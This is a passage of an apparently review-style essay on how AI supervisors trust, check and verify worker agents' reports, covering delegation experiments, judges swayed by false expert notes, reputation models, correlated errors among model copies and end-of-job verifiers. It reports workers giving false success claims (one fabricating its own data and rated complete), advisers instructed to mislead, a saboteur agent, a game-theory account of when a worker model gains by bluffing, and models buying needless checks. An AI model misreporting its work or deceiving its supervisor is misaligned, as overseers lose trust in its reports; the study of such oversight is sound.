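Opus 5 averaged 6.3 tool-calling turns per question when it searched alone and 3.2 when it delegated. Even a very careful supervisor would take fewer turns once a worker was doing the searching, and the researchers had removed Opus 5's file tools in the delegated runs, so it could only assign work. GPT-5.6 Sol kept its tools but was instructed to leave the reading to the worker. Because neither supervisor was free to open a file, the experiment can't show whether they stopped checking out of trust in the worker.

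Wang and Mannby present reduced checking as a hypothesis. They propose testing it by keeping the delegation the same and either forcing or forbidding one look at the original record, but they haven't run this test. A simpler test would be to give Opus 5 its file tools back and count how often it used them before accepting a report.

Opus 5 could have sent a second worker to check, though another copy of Haiku might well have made the same mistake. It could also have asked for the exact wording of the records. In a smaller test with 40 questions, errors fell from 15 to 3 with a verifier that required the worker to quote the original record, and to 1 with a verifier that was told only that the files might be unreliable. So a team could avoid most of these errors, at least when something prompted it to look for them.

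In another experiment, which had no file system, five models each received a worker's report without its source. When false information had misled the worker, the model reading the report repeated the error in 751 of 757 trials. When the researchers also supplied the source, the models made no errors in 780 trials. The models could recognise the error when given the evidence, but the experiment did not require them to look for it. Accepting the report without the source was not necessarily over-trust, because a model with no other evidence does best to believe a worker that is usually right.

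How a report reaches a model also seems to affect whether the model accepts it. Wang and Mannby gave models the same false report in two ways. The models accepted it in 102 of 120 trials when it came as the result of a call to a worker, and in 18 of 39 when it came as a message from another agent. Models may be more likely to treat a report as evidence when it arrives where search results normally do.

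The errors did not recur in a code repository, where a single search could answer the question. This is encouraging for software tasks, where checks are often easy. It fits the idea that supervisors check when checking takes little effort, but one result isn't enough to establish this.

Little direct evidence shows how supervisors that keep their tools behave in ordinary use. Smyth and colleagues' paper on OverclaimBench quotes Anthropic's acknowledgement that Opus 5 can relay workers' claims without verifying them. This confirms that the failure happens outside Wang and Mannby's experiment, but it doesn't show how often it happens or how many of those claims were worth checking.

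### Checking the work and then deferring

In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) studied AI judges that could check an agent's work and did so. Each judge had to decide whether the agent had completed a task. It had the full record of the agent's work and tools to run code, search databases or open files, depending on the task. The researchers told the judges to investigate before deciding, and used programs that tested the results to establish the correct verdicts.

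Four judges assessed work from five collections of tasks. Each judged every item three times without help, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then repeated this with a note that an expert had already reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite verdict. The note was therefore false whenever the judge had been right.

The note led every judge to reverse some correct verdicts in every collection, up to 40% in the worst case. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reversed 18% of its correct verdicts across all five collections.

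In one example, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. A judge without the note confirmed that all 200 were there and was 99% sure the agent had succeeded. With the note, the judge ran similar checks and wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success, but still ruled that the agent had failed. It explained, "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence."

A judge is sometimes right to defer to an expert. If the two make errors independently, Bayes' rule implies that the judge should go with whichever of them is more reliable. A judge that is 99% sure should therefore change its verdict only for an expert who is right more than 99% of the time, and the note gave no reason to think this expert was that reliable.

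Brown and colleagues had three AI models classify the judges' errors by comparing each overturned verdict with the same judge's work without the note. The models classified 67% of Sonnet 4.6's errors and 75% of Claude Opus 4.7's (the paper sometimes calls it 4.6) as cases where the judge reached the right conclusion and then abandoned it. In the rest, the judge invented support for the note or stopped investigating too soon. Errors by the other two judges, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B, were spread more evenly across these types. The exact shares are uncertain because Opus 4.7 was also one of the three classifying models.

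In one example of stopping too soon, a judge acted much like a supervisor accepting a false success. An agent was supposed to analyse a database of about 300,000 employees, but it made up its own tables with 12 rows and analysed those. Without a note about the work, the judge looked at the real tables, found the problem and rated the work 25% complete. With a note stating that the work met every requirement, the judge noticed that the agent seemed to have created the data, but called this a minor concern and rated the work 95% complete. The judge made 11 tool calls with the note and 30 without it.

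Telling a judge to investigate more may not be enough. The two Claude judges were more likely to defer to the note in runs where they took more turns, while the other two judges were less likely to. The extra investigation may not have been the cause, because a judge that finds evidence against the note may keep looking for a way to reconcile the two, and difficult cases probably take more turns as well.

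### How the wording and source of a note matter

Brown and colleagues also varied how confident the note sounded, which few experiments have done with a judge that has tools. They gave Sonnet 4.6 a list of possible errors and asked which ones it saw in an agent's work. Notes saying the errors were "definitely" present made it report the most additional errors, followed by "likely", "appears" and "might". In the separate pass-or-fail test, even notes from a reviewer who admitted to only skimming the work overturned about one in ten correct verdicts.

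So a more confident claim had more influence on Sonnet 4.6, even though it could examine the work itself. This may have been reasonable, because someone who writes "definitely" may be right more often than someone who writes "might". But Sonnet 4.6 had no track record showing how reliable these reviewers were. Even the half-hearted remark influenced it, which suggests that it trusted them too readily.

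The effect also varied by source. It was largest for a note attributed to an expert and smallest for one attributed to another AI judge, though it was substantial for every source. A note asking Sonnet 4.6 to look for the errors influenced it much less than one asserting that they were there. A supervisor might therefore be less easily swayed by its own worker than by these notes from an outside reviewer. The experiment also didn't test how much weight a judge gives to an agent's account of its own work.

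In four of the five collections, false notes claiming that work had failed did more damage than false notes claiming that it had succeeded. The exception was a set of software repairs. Most false reports from workers claim success, so the overall rates may overstate the risk of a supervisor accepting bad work.

When Sonnet 4.6 was given a one-sentence instruction not to rely on earlier reviews, the note overturned 5% of its correct verdicts, down from 18%. But the note also corrected only 12% of its wrong verdicts, down from 30%. If all wrong verdicts are equally harmful, these rates imply that the instruction helps only when notes that contradict the judge are wrong more than about 58% of the time. Most real reviewers are probably more reliable than that, so an instruction that makes a supervisor harder to fool can still make it less accurate overall.

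### Rating advice correctly but following it anyway

The judges in that study often changed their verdicts after finding the right answer. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between what models could tell about advice and how they used it. GPT-5 advised six other models on three kinds of task: finding a safe download among risky websites, choosing the best of four online listings while avoiding a scam, and picking the one code change out of four that fixed a security problem.

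GPT-5 had the right answers, and the researchers told it either to help or to mislead the models it advised. Those models weren't told which. On average, they succeeded on about 71% of tasks without advice, 91% with helpful advice and 31% with misleading advice.

The researchers then asked the models to rate each suggestion from −1 (completely against the goal) to 1 (the best thing to do). On average, the models rated misleading suggestions −0.47 and helpful ones 0.54. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the models could evaluate the advice but did not because they trusted the adviser too naively.

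That may be right, but averages can't show that a model followed the suggestions it would have rated badly. For example, it could give most misleading suggestions a very low score and follow only the few it mistook for good advice. Asking for a rating also makes a model evaluate the advice, which it might not otherwise have done. This is the same difference between ability and use, since a supervisor may be able to spot a bad report but never check for one.

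These success rates imply that a model does better with an adviser than without one if the adviser is honest more than about two thirds of the time. A supervisor whose workers are usually honest could therefore gain from following advice as these models did, even though it would do very badly with a dishonest worker.

The researchers also built a system that obtains a model's own choice, extracts the adviser's recommended choice, and asks for a rating of that recommendation, all in separate contexts. A formula then combines the results. With misleading advice, the system raised the success rate by 36 percentage points to about 67%. With helpful advice, it lowered the rate by 17 points to about 74%. Both figures are close to the 71% models achieved alone, so the system may work largely by ignoring the adviser.

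The study had only 24 tasks, including four with websites, so the average effects are more reliable than any comparison between models. On the coding tasks, the models could not run the code, which a supervisor of software work normally can do.

### Needless checks when the odds are known

Most models have a different problem when a task states the odds and costs. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) gave seven models 324 scenarios about working with unreliable partners. In each one, the model made three decisions in a row, such as whether to rely on a partner, test it, help it or do the job without it. The instructions stated how likely each partner was to succeed, how its performance might change, and what every action and failure would cost.

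With all of this specified, the researchers could calculate the best decision at each stage. If $h$ is what the model has seen so far and $a$ is an action, the expected total cost from stage $t$ onwards is

$$Q_t(h,a) = \mathbb{E}[c_t \mid h,a] + \sum_o P(o \mid h,a)\,V_{t+1}(h,a,o)$$

The first term is the expected cost at this stage. The second is the expected cost of the later stages, calculated by multiplying the probability of each result $o$ that the model might observe by $V$, the lowest expected cost from that point on, and adding up the products. The best action is the one with the lowest total. This extends the checking rule to several decisions, since a test can now be worth running because it improves later choices.

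GPT-5.6 Sol made the best decision at all three stages in 314 of the 324 scenarios, or 96.9%. The last column of the table covers 15 scenarios that are explained below it:

| Model | Best decision at all three stages | Accepted a small cost to learn about a partner (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 12 |
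| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 0 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 3 |

The six models other than Sol repeatedly bought tests they didn't need. In 32 scenarios where the best first decision was not to test, Sonnet 5 bought a test in 29 and Gemini in 26. In one of these scenarios, all six models bought a test that cost 0.30 but reduced the expected cost of later mistakes by only 0.046.

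Across all the models, 61 of the 108 needless tests would have been useless even if they had been free, because no possible result would have led to a better decision. This happens, for example, when a supervisor tests a worker whose job it is going to redo anyway.

Some models also skipped worthwhile tests, though less often. In the 42 scenarios where testing was the best first decision, Haiku skipped it in 8 and Qwen in 5.

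A supervisor can also learn about workers by giving them work. In the 15 scenarios in the last column, the best first action had a slightly higher immediate cost but showed how reliable a partner was. In one, a model could rely on a single adviser's route at an expected immediate cost of 1.860, or reserve two advisers' routes for 1.837. If it reserved both, it would learn only that at least one route had worked. Over all three stages, the cost was 8.681 for relying on one adviser and 9.282 for reserving both routes.

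Sonnet 5 made the cheaper immediate choice in 14 of the 15 scenarios. Seven of them had a counterpart in which the model could buy a separate check that was worth its price, and it did so every time. So Sonnet 5 paid for information labelled as a check but overlooked the same kind of information when it came from ordinary work. The number of checks a supervisor makes therefore doesn't show how well it decides whom to trust.

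### Why stated odds differ from confident prose

These results may not conflict with the experiments in which models accepted bad reports, because the tasks differ in what the model must estimate. In a scenario by Chu and Huang, a model might read that a partner has a 70% chance of being reliable and that a test costs 0.30. A supervisor that reads "All tests pass" has neither number and must estimate the quantities in the checking rule itself. A confident tone can distort its estimate of how often the worker is wrong, whereas a model that is given the probability doesn't need to estimate it.

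The scenarios also list testing among the available actions, which is a cue that checking is possible. A report that a job is finished contains no such cue, and the easiest next step is to continue with the task. A model could therefore buy too many tests when they are offered and still fail to check an ordinary report.

Results for the same models suggest that performance on one kind of task doesn't predict performance on the other. GPT-5.6 Sol handled stated odds almost perfectly, but in Wang and Mannby's experiment it accepted 44 wrong answers when a weaker worker did the reading. Sonnet 5, which bought many needless tests, was wrong in 98% of trials when it had only a report from a worker exposed to false information. However, neither model was free to choose whether to check in those experiments, so the comparison doesn't show that they would skip a check they could make.

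Better estimates of reliability may not be enough either, because models can have the correct probabilities and still choose the wrong action. In 24 of the scenarios, Chu and Huang also gave the models the exact probabilities implied by the evidence so far. GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six mistakes but got three decisions wrong that it had previously got right. Haiku corrected six of its eight mistakes but made five new ones.

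The scenarios contained no real work. The models had no tools, each played every scenario once, and the costs were only numbers in a prompt. A real check takes up turns and context, which might make a supervisor less likely to run one.

### Sending work back without new evidence

An unneeded test only wastes resources, but rejecting good work can also make it worse. Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, studied this with teams of AI agents that wrote business reports about 43 laptops. Two teams reported on each laptop, with the same worker instructions and the same models in each role. The manager of one team could send work back up to twice, while the other manager could only comment.

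Five AI judges rated the reports from 1 to 5. Reports from teams whose manager could demand revisions scored slightly lower for usefulness (4.62 on average, compared with 4.72) and lower for clarity. They were about the same length but contained 53% more hedging words, such as "may" and "could". The teams that wrote them used 51.5% more tokens.

First drafts contained about as much hedging as reports from the other teams, but second drafts, written after the manager sent work back, contained more. In a typical revision, writers kept 88% of the previous draft. They mainly softened existing claims and added qualifications.

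Extra hedging would help a supervisor if it marked the claims that were doubtful, but Agachan and colleagues couldn't tell whether it did. The lower scores might also partly reflect the judges' preference for confident wording, as several AI judges in the earlier experiments marked down correct answers just for sounding unsure. Two people compared the reports on 20 of the laptops and preferred those from the teams without revisions in 21 of the 39 comparisons that weren't ties, close to an even split.

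Agachan and colleagues argue that a manager's power to send work back is useful when the manager can verify something and harmful when it can only give an opinion. Their experiment supports only the claim about harm, and only weakly. The researchers could check only the laptops' specifications against known facts, and 85 of the 86 reports got every specification right. The managers had almost no factual errors to find, so the experiment couldn't show whether sending work back helps when a check has found a real mistake.

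## Reputation, tenure and track record

Nearly all the supervisors in these experiments had to judge a report without knowing how the worker's earlier reports had turned out. A manager of people usually knows something about this, which helps in deciding whom to believe. Workers who expect the manager to remember also have a reason not to bluff. An employee with a perfect record who retires tomorrow has given the manager plenty of evidence, but has little left to lose by bluffing. A new hire on probation has a lot to lose, but the manager has no record to go on.

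### Why people protect a good name

Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models situations in which one agent must decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain, and can judge reliability only from conduct. The other agent becomes credible by repeatedly supplying accurate and valuable information. An adviser who means harm therefore has a reason to behave for a while exactly like one who means well, since each honest report makes the next one more influential. At some point, the adviser may benefit from using that trust to deceive the listener.

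Suppose a worker model gets a reward of 1 for each honest report while its supervisor trusts it. A bluff would add 5, but half the time the supervisor would find out and never use the worker again. With $N$ reports still to come, the worker loses an expected $0.5N$ by bluffing, so it gains overall if fewer than ten remain. If the bluff added 50, the worker would gain overall if fewer than a hundred remained. A trusted worker is therefore most likely to bluff when the reward for bluffing is unusually large or when few reports remain.

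A known end date can remove a worker's incentive to build a reputation at all. On the last job, a self-interested worker has no reason to protect her reputation, so the supervisor expects a bluff whatever the worker did before. Honesty on the second-last job therefore earns the worker nothing, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier job. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, showed that a small amount of uncertainty about the players' payoffs can make reputation matter again in such a game. If the supervisor sees even a slight chance that the worker prefers honesty, a dishonest worker can gain by acting like an honest one on early jobs.

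People seem to guard their credibility. In *Fool Me Once*, Cooper, Hamman and Weber (2020) ran an experiment in which a leader had private information about an investment and could recommend it to followers. Investing was often better for the leader than for the followers, but leaders still held back some recommendations that might have made them money, because followers who felt misled would be harder to persuade later.

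### How people revise their trust

Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that people give advice less weight than their own opinion and form a view of an adviser quickly. They also found that advisers lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one.

The last finding can be good reasoning, even if it may look unfair to advisers. Suppose good workers get 2% of their reports wrong and bad workers get 30% wrong. A wrong report is then 15 times as likely from a bad worker as from a good one (0.30/0.02). A right report is only 1.4 times as likely from a good worker as from a bad one (0.98/0.70), so it takes about eight right reports to offset one wrong one.

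Judging workers by their track record works only if the supervisor catches incorrect reports. If nobody checks, every report looks like a success, so good and bad workers build up the same flawless record.

### A worker that started minutes ago

An AI worker usually starts with no memory of earlier tasks and ends its run by sending its report. In the example above, its $N$ is zero, so the threat of losing future work doesn't deter it from bluffing. It also has no career that a bluff would advance. Any incentive to be honest has to come earlier, during training, when a penalty for false reports would affect every later copy of the model. The developer also risks losing customers, but that pressure affects any single report only indirectly.

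Evidence from a track record applies much better across copies of a model than across people with the same job title, who may differ enormously in how careful they are. Two runs of one model with the same instructions differ mostly by chance, so a supervisor that has never used a particular worker can rely on tests of other copies.

The earlier workers A and B are right equally often, but A's confident reports are wrong 2.6% of the time and B's 16.5%. If a developer initially thinks its model is equally likely to be like A or B, then checks 20 confident reports and finds 3 wrong, the chance that the model is like B rises to about 95%. At 1 unit of effort per check, this takes 20 units, and the result applies to every copy of the model. With human workers, someone would have to repeat the checks for each new hire.

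A worker's track record goes out of date when something that affects its behaviour changes. A developer can replace the model behind a familiar name between one task and the next, whereas a person's habits rarely change overnight. A change of prompt can matter too, because, as Chu and Huang point out, a partner's success with guidance is limited evidence of how it will do alone. In one of their scenarios, an agent assigns jobs in different areas, and a software update alters a partner's performance in only one of them. The partner's results in other areas then provide no evidence about the updated area, and its earlier results in the updated area are only partly useful.

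A supervisor can allow for this by giving each past result the weight it deserves. Feng, Yang and Poria (2026), in *Σ-Mem*, built a memory that does so automatically. It represents each task $x$ as a vector $\phi(x)$ of length 1, so that similar tasks point in similar directions. Their equations imply that worker $p$'s score for a new task is

$$s_p(x) = \eta \sum_i \gamma^{a_i}\, c_{p,i}\, \big(\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x_i)\big)^2$$

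Here $c_{p,i}$ is 1 if the worker was right on past task $i$ and −1 if it was wrong, $a_i$ is the number of results recorded since, $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that reduces the weight of older results, and $\eta$ is a constant. A recent success counts nearly in full if the task was almost identical, but successes on unrelated tasks don't count.

On subjects outside its training, using this score to choose a worker before any had answered gave better results than a majority vote or always using the single best worker. But the memory learns from outside feedback on which answers were right, and a supervisor that accepts every report unchecked doesn't have that feedback.

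### Agreement among copies

The similarity that makes a test of one copy informative about all the others also makes a second opinion from a copy less valuable. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, start from an old result about independent opinions. If advisers are each right more often than not and make their errors independently, a majority of them becomes almost certain to be right as their number grows. On a question with two possible answers, $K$ such advisers who are each right with probability $p$ and all agree are right with probability

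$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^K}$$

Copies of a model may not err independently, because a misleading log that fools one can fool them all. Suppose each copy is right 80% of the time, and that 10% of questions contain a trap that catches every copy. On the other 90%, each copy slips independently one time in nine, which accounts for the rest of its errors. This is how often a unanimous answer is right:

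| Workers who all agree | All errors independent | Half of each worker's errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 98.5% | 86.2% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 73.5% |

Ten agreeing copies are less reassuring here than a single report. When there is no trap, at least one of the ten usually makes a mistake and breaks the agreement, whereas all ten always agree when there is a trap. A nine-to-one vote would be far more reassuring because it rules out a trap. Sasahara and colleagues cite related work that calls this the "paradox of unanimity". The effect depends on how often copies make separate mistakes. If they only ever made the same mistakes, ten agreeing copies would be exactly as reassuring as one.

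Some disagreement is normal even among excellent workers. If 20 independent workers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, but about 61% of votes still have at least two workers on each side. A supervisor whose workers disagree much less often than this should suspect shared errors, unless the questions are easy or the workers' accuracy varies a lot.

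An experiment with real models gives a hint of the same problem. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) let models consult four peers, the strongest of which was Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini 3 Flash and the larger Gemini 3 Pro gained little from the advice. The researchers guess that both models already had the strongest peer's knowledge.

### When models see a track record

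Models don't always use the track records they are shown. In their first experiments, Zhou and colleagues trained small models to answer maths and coding questions with the help of two peers. Each model saw five earlier rounds in which one peer had always been right and the other always wrong. The researchers swapped the peers' roles in the final round, so a model that relied on the record should have followed the wrong peer and done badly. But when one model, Qwen 2.5-3B, could read the peers' reasoning, its accuracy barely changed, going from 86.5% to 81.1% in maths and from 86.5% to 89.2% in coding. It was evidently judging the arguments and paying little attention to who had made them.

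As a result, the model's accuracy dropped to 48.7% in maths and 32.4% in coding when both peers were wrong. The same model scored about 64% in both subjects when the researchers trained it to work without peers.

Their remedy is to split the decision into two steps. The model first sees only the peers' track record and describes how reliable each peer has been. It then sees the new question and the peers' answers, with its own description in place of the raw record. Without any training, this raised Qwen 2.5-3B's coding accuracy from 50.0% to 75.7% when the peers gave answers without reasoning.

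Larger models can read a peer's track record well when they have to. The frontier models named the most reliable peer more than 85% of the time, and smaller models gradually learned to do so through training. In a harder test, one of four peers was always right and the other three defended answers with planted errors. On general-knowledge questions, the two-step method raised Gemini 3 Flash from 84.4% to 97.8% and GPT-5.2 from 85.6% to 88.9%. These tests had only 90 questions, so GPT-5.2's gain was three more right answers.

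A model that uses its peers' track records can also be misled by them. When the researchers swapped the peers' roles again, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy with the two-step method dropped by more than 40%, because it had learned to trust a peer that had been reliable but now gave a wrong answer.

Those experiments gave the models a ready-made track record. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) tested how models build one themselves over a series of games. Four agents each solve an arithmetic puzzle, and their answers together form a password. Three of the agents are copies of the model under test, and the fourth follows a script. An agent can pay a coin to solve another agent's puzzle itself. An agent that submits a wrong password is eliminated, and if nobody submits a password in a round, a random agent is eliminated. Each model also played without any memory of earlier games, which showed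 how cautious it was with unfamiliar agents.

| Model | Checks per game, no memory | Checks, scripted teammate always right | Checks, teammate wrong in first game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 |

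The first four models cut their checks by roughly 60% to 85% when their teammate was reliable. After an early failure, most of them checked more than they did with a reliable teammate, but Sonnet's total didn't change.

These totals include checks on the other copies, so they may not show which teammates a model distrusted. After the early failure, GPT-5.1 checked less overall than it did without memory, but it checked the scripted teammate nearly three times as often per game, and that teammate's share of its checks rose from 7% to 48%. Gemini 3.1 Pro also singled out the teammate that had failed. The two Claude models went back to checking the whole team, including agents that had made no mistakes.

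Trust was slower to return than to form, much as Yaniv and Kleinberger found with people. The timing of failures mattered as well as their number. After two failures in a row at the start, Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at the teammate that had failed, compared with 24% when the failures came in games 1 and 5. Chen suggests that the models carry a compressed story from game to game, and that two failures together make it clearer. Another possibility is that some agents missed the later failure. Nobody told them when the teammate was wrong, and by game 5 they may have been checking too little to notice.

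GPT-5.1 earned the most coins in all six versions of the game, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which checked the most, earned the least. About 99% of Gemini's eliminations followed rounds in which nobody submitted a password. But the game penalizes hesitation heavily, and the scripted teammate was wrong in at most three games out of eleven, so these results don't show that checking less would be better elsewhere. The models adjusted to the teammate's record, but Chen didn't calculate the best amount of checking, so they may have adjusted too much or too little.

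Chu and Huang could identify the best choice in their scenarios because these stated all the odds and costs. They wrote 36 pairs of histories with a partner and asked for one decision after each history. In every pair, Sonnet 5 changed its decision when the evidence called for a change and otherwise kept it. Yet it made the best choice after both histories in only 31 pairs. In one case, the best policy was to keep an ordinary contract after the partner succeeded and move to one tied to performance after a failure. Sonnet chose the performance contract after the success and an even more protective one after the failure, so it adjusted in the right direction but was too cautious both times.

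### Knowing whom to trust and acting on it

Even an accurate view of a partner is useless if it doesn't affect the decision. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, had five agents negotiate 20 deals in a row, with four votes needed for each. One agent secretly wanted every negotiation to fail. After each one, the agents scored how far they trusted each other from 0 to 1, and only these scores carried over to the next. In one version, an agent counted each counterpart's good and bad acts, and a program computed the score as

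$$\text{trust} = \frac{\text{good} + 1}{\text{good} + \text{bad} + 2}$$

with older acts counting for less. A stranger therefore starts at 0.5.

By the fifth game of the main version, the agents gave the saboteur the lowest score in at least 82.5% of assessments, but the scores alone didn't significantly increase agreements. In a version with fewer hard bargainers, agents based on xAI's Grok-4.1-Fast agreed in 45.5% of games without scores, and in up to 68.5% when they had both the scores and instructions for using them in proposals and votes. The instructions didn't significantly increase agreements when the scores were random or all set to 0.5, so the agents needed both informative scores and instructions.

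To test whether the instructions had only improved the agents' scores, Sarker and colleagues gave instructed agents the scores that uninstructed agents had formed. Agreement still rose by 16.5 to 30.5 percentage points in the same version of the game. The uninstructed agents had therefore had enough information to reach those deals. In some of their private notes, they wrote that a proposer was trustworthy but that it was too early in the negotiation to settle.

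The results varied by model. Agents based on Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the saboteur even more reliably under one scoring method but gained less from the instructions. Reaching an agreement is also different from finding a correct answer, and suspecting a saboteur's motives is different from doubting a careless worker's facts. But a supervisor could easily show the same gap, reading that a worker's confident reports are wrong one time in six and accepting the next one anyway.

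### What models use when there is no record

When a model has no record of a source's past accuracy, it may rely on the source's identity. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) asked four models yes-or-no questions and told them that one to nine friends, experts or other language models had all given the same answer. That answer was right at random half the time, so the kind of source named gave no information about accuracy.

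On questions about a short passage, the models followed a wrong answer from nine experts 36.5% of the time and one from nine language models 16.0% of the time. They got 10% to 12% of questions wrong with no advice, so the language-model label had little influence. Wrong answers from friends had about as much influence as those from language models. The pattern was similar for multi-step reasoning questions and moral judgements.

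In a second experiment, a human and a language model disagreed. When the models changed their original answer, 81% to 95% of the changes, depending on the type of question, went towards the human when the human was an expert. When the human was a friend, only 28% to 40% did. The models changed their answers in at most 13% of cases, though.

Following nine experts isn't obviously a mistake, because nine real experts who agree are usually right and the models couldn't have known that these answers were random. The weakness is that anyone can write "expert" in a prompt. Brown and colleagues found a similar order of influence with judges that had tools.

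A label also matters less when a model can see a source's past performance. In *Human aversion?* (2025), Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha had GPT-4 combine two numerical predictions after seeing how far off each source had been in the previous round. When both sources made similarly large errors, GPT-4 gave predictions labelled "human" about 1.5 percentage points less weight than predictions from an unnamed source. Each unit of error in the previous round lowered a source's weight by about 0.29 points, so the label lowered it about as much as five units of error. The paper treats this as a systematic bias against people, but the effect is small. It could also be different if the label included the word "expert".

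### Whether the missing cues are a loss

A supervisor with no record of its workers' accuracy may rely on their tone. Sah's experiments with people support this, since participants followed confident strangers most closely when they had no information about the strangers' accuracy. A supervisor's workers may all be copies of one model, in which case labels won't help it choose between them. If it behaves like Zhou and colleagues' small models, it will then judge each report by how convincing it is, and false reports can be very convincing.

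But a supervising model may also be better off without some of the cues that people use. At Clapham, the installer's long service reassured his supervisor, although nobody had ever inspected his work properly. Years of service can also make a check awkward, because an experienced colleague may take it as an insult. A supervising model can avoid this awkwardness, because it has no friendship to protect and a worker model whose run has ended can't take offence.

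Losing a misleading cue helps only if the supervisor then checks more, rather than relying on tone, which is also a poor guide. A model's name can also replace long service as a reason to trust it. A developer may hear that a model leads the benchmarks and stop checking its reports, even though a high score for solving problems is weak evidence that the model will report that it skipped half the tests.

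Which worry matters more depends on whether supervisors would stop relying on tone if they had a good record of a model's past reports. Researchers could test this by giving a supervisor the results of 200 checked reports from one model, in which confident reports were wrong as often as hesitant ones, and then varying the tone of the next report. A supervisor that learned from the record would ignore the tone. If it still accepted the confident version more often, a track record would not be enough to stop the over-trust.

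## Trials of ways to make supervisors check

A supervisor that checks its workers' results doesn't have to rely on the workers' tone or reputation. Researchers have tried several ways to add such checks, from a reviewing model at the end of a job to tests that the supervisor writes before the job starts. Some trials counted both false acceptances and false rejections, while others counted only one.

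### A verifier at the end of the job

Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, added a final verifier to agents that served simulated shop and airline customers. The verifier was the same model that had done the work. After each conversation, it read at most the last eight messages, each cut to 300 characters, and passed or rejected the result without access to the customer database. A separate program determined which results were correct.

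| Tasks | Result | Runs | Refused by the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | Wrong | 137 | 83 (61%) |
| Shop | Right | 92 | 16 (17%) |
| Airline | Wrong | 41 | 25 (61%) |
| Airline | Right | 17 | 7 (41%) |

In the shop tasks, the verifier cut false acceptances from 57.2% to 21.0% of all runs. It added about $0.008 to the cost of a run. If each missed error costs $L$ dollars and each wrongly refused result costs $R$ dollars to redo, the checking rule says the verifier pays when

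$$\frac{83}{229}L > 0.008 + \frac{16}{229}R$$

or when $L$ exceeds about $0.02 + 0.19R$. If redoing a job only means running the agent again for a cent or two, the verifier pays once an error costs about 2.5 cents. But suppose a person has to look at all 99 refused runs, at $5 each. An error must then cost about $6, and nearly all of that comes from the person's time. Zhang and colleagues counted only the cost of running the models.

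The workers in this trial were wrong more often than they were right, which makes the verifier look more useful than it would be with more accurate workers. If a worker were wrong only 5% of the time and the verifier refused the same shares of wrong and right results, then out of 1,000 results it would refuse about 30 of the 50 wrong ones and 165 of the 950 right ones. The verifier would be worth using only if a missed error did at least five and a half times or so as much harm as a wrongly refused result.

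The verifier also did better than Advani's judges, which could barely distinguish false successes from real ones on tasks from the same benchmark. One possible reason is that Zhang and colleagues treated any conversation that ended normally as a claim of completion. Some of the failures the verifier caught may therefore have been visibly unfinished, with no confident closing message to mislead it. The results also combine six models, each checking its own work. The drop in false acceptances ranged from 6 percentage points for one DeepSeek model to 100 for Claude Haiku, although Haiku's figure is based on ten pairs of runs.

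A refusal at the end can't undo a refund the agent has already issued, so $L$ should include only the harm that refusing prevents. Zhang and colleagues also tried to prevent errors by giving agents a prewritten plan for each task. In a separate set of shop tasks, this raised the share of correct results by about 7 percentage points compared with shuffled text of the same length. They estimated that the plan was worth more than the verifier when a false acceptance cost $2, but less when it cost $200. A system that combined both with several other controls avoided only slightly more false acceptances than the verifier alone, at twelve times the added cost.

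### Checks written before the work starts

*Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) had the supervisor decide at the start what a good result would look like, instead of leaving a verifier to work it out at the end. The supervisor splits the task into parts and writes checks for each part, either as short programs or as instructions for a model that judges the result. A worker that fails any check tries again, up to a limit, after which the supervisor makes a new plan. The supervisor writes the checks before the worker reports, so a confident tone can't affect which checks it runs.

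One of the maths problems asked whether some value of $x$ can never solve this equation, whatever the value of $a$:

$$(1+a)x^4 + x^3 - (3a+2)x^2 - 4a = 0$$

The worker proposed 2 and −2. Substituting 2 gives 16 = 0, which is never true, but substituting −2 gives 0 = 0, which is always true, so −2 is wrong. A general verifier accepted both values, but a program the supervisor had written into its plan caught the mistake, and the worker corrected it on the next attempt.

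Xu and colleagues compared their system with one whose general verifier, a small model with tools, only checked the work against the worker's instructions. Each cell gives the result with the general verifier first and with planned checks second:

| Tasks | Final answers right | Wrong work passed | Right work refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard programming | 28.4%, 40.5% | 71.6%, 23.0% | 0%, 21.6% |
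| Easier programming | 89.0%, 93.9% | 13.5%, 2.1% | 0.7%, 18.6% |
| Olympiad maths | 29.0%, 41.2% | 65.4%, 55.4% | 1.4%, 1.0% |
| School maths | 87.0%, 93.6% | 12.8%, 6.4% | 1.8%, 0.4% |
| Questions about news articles | 77.6%, 78.2% | 18.8%, 21.2% | 14.2%, 4.8% |

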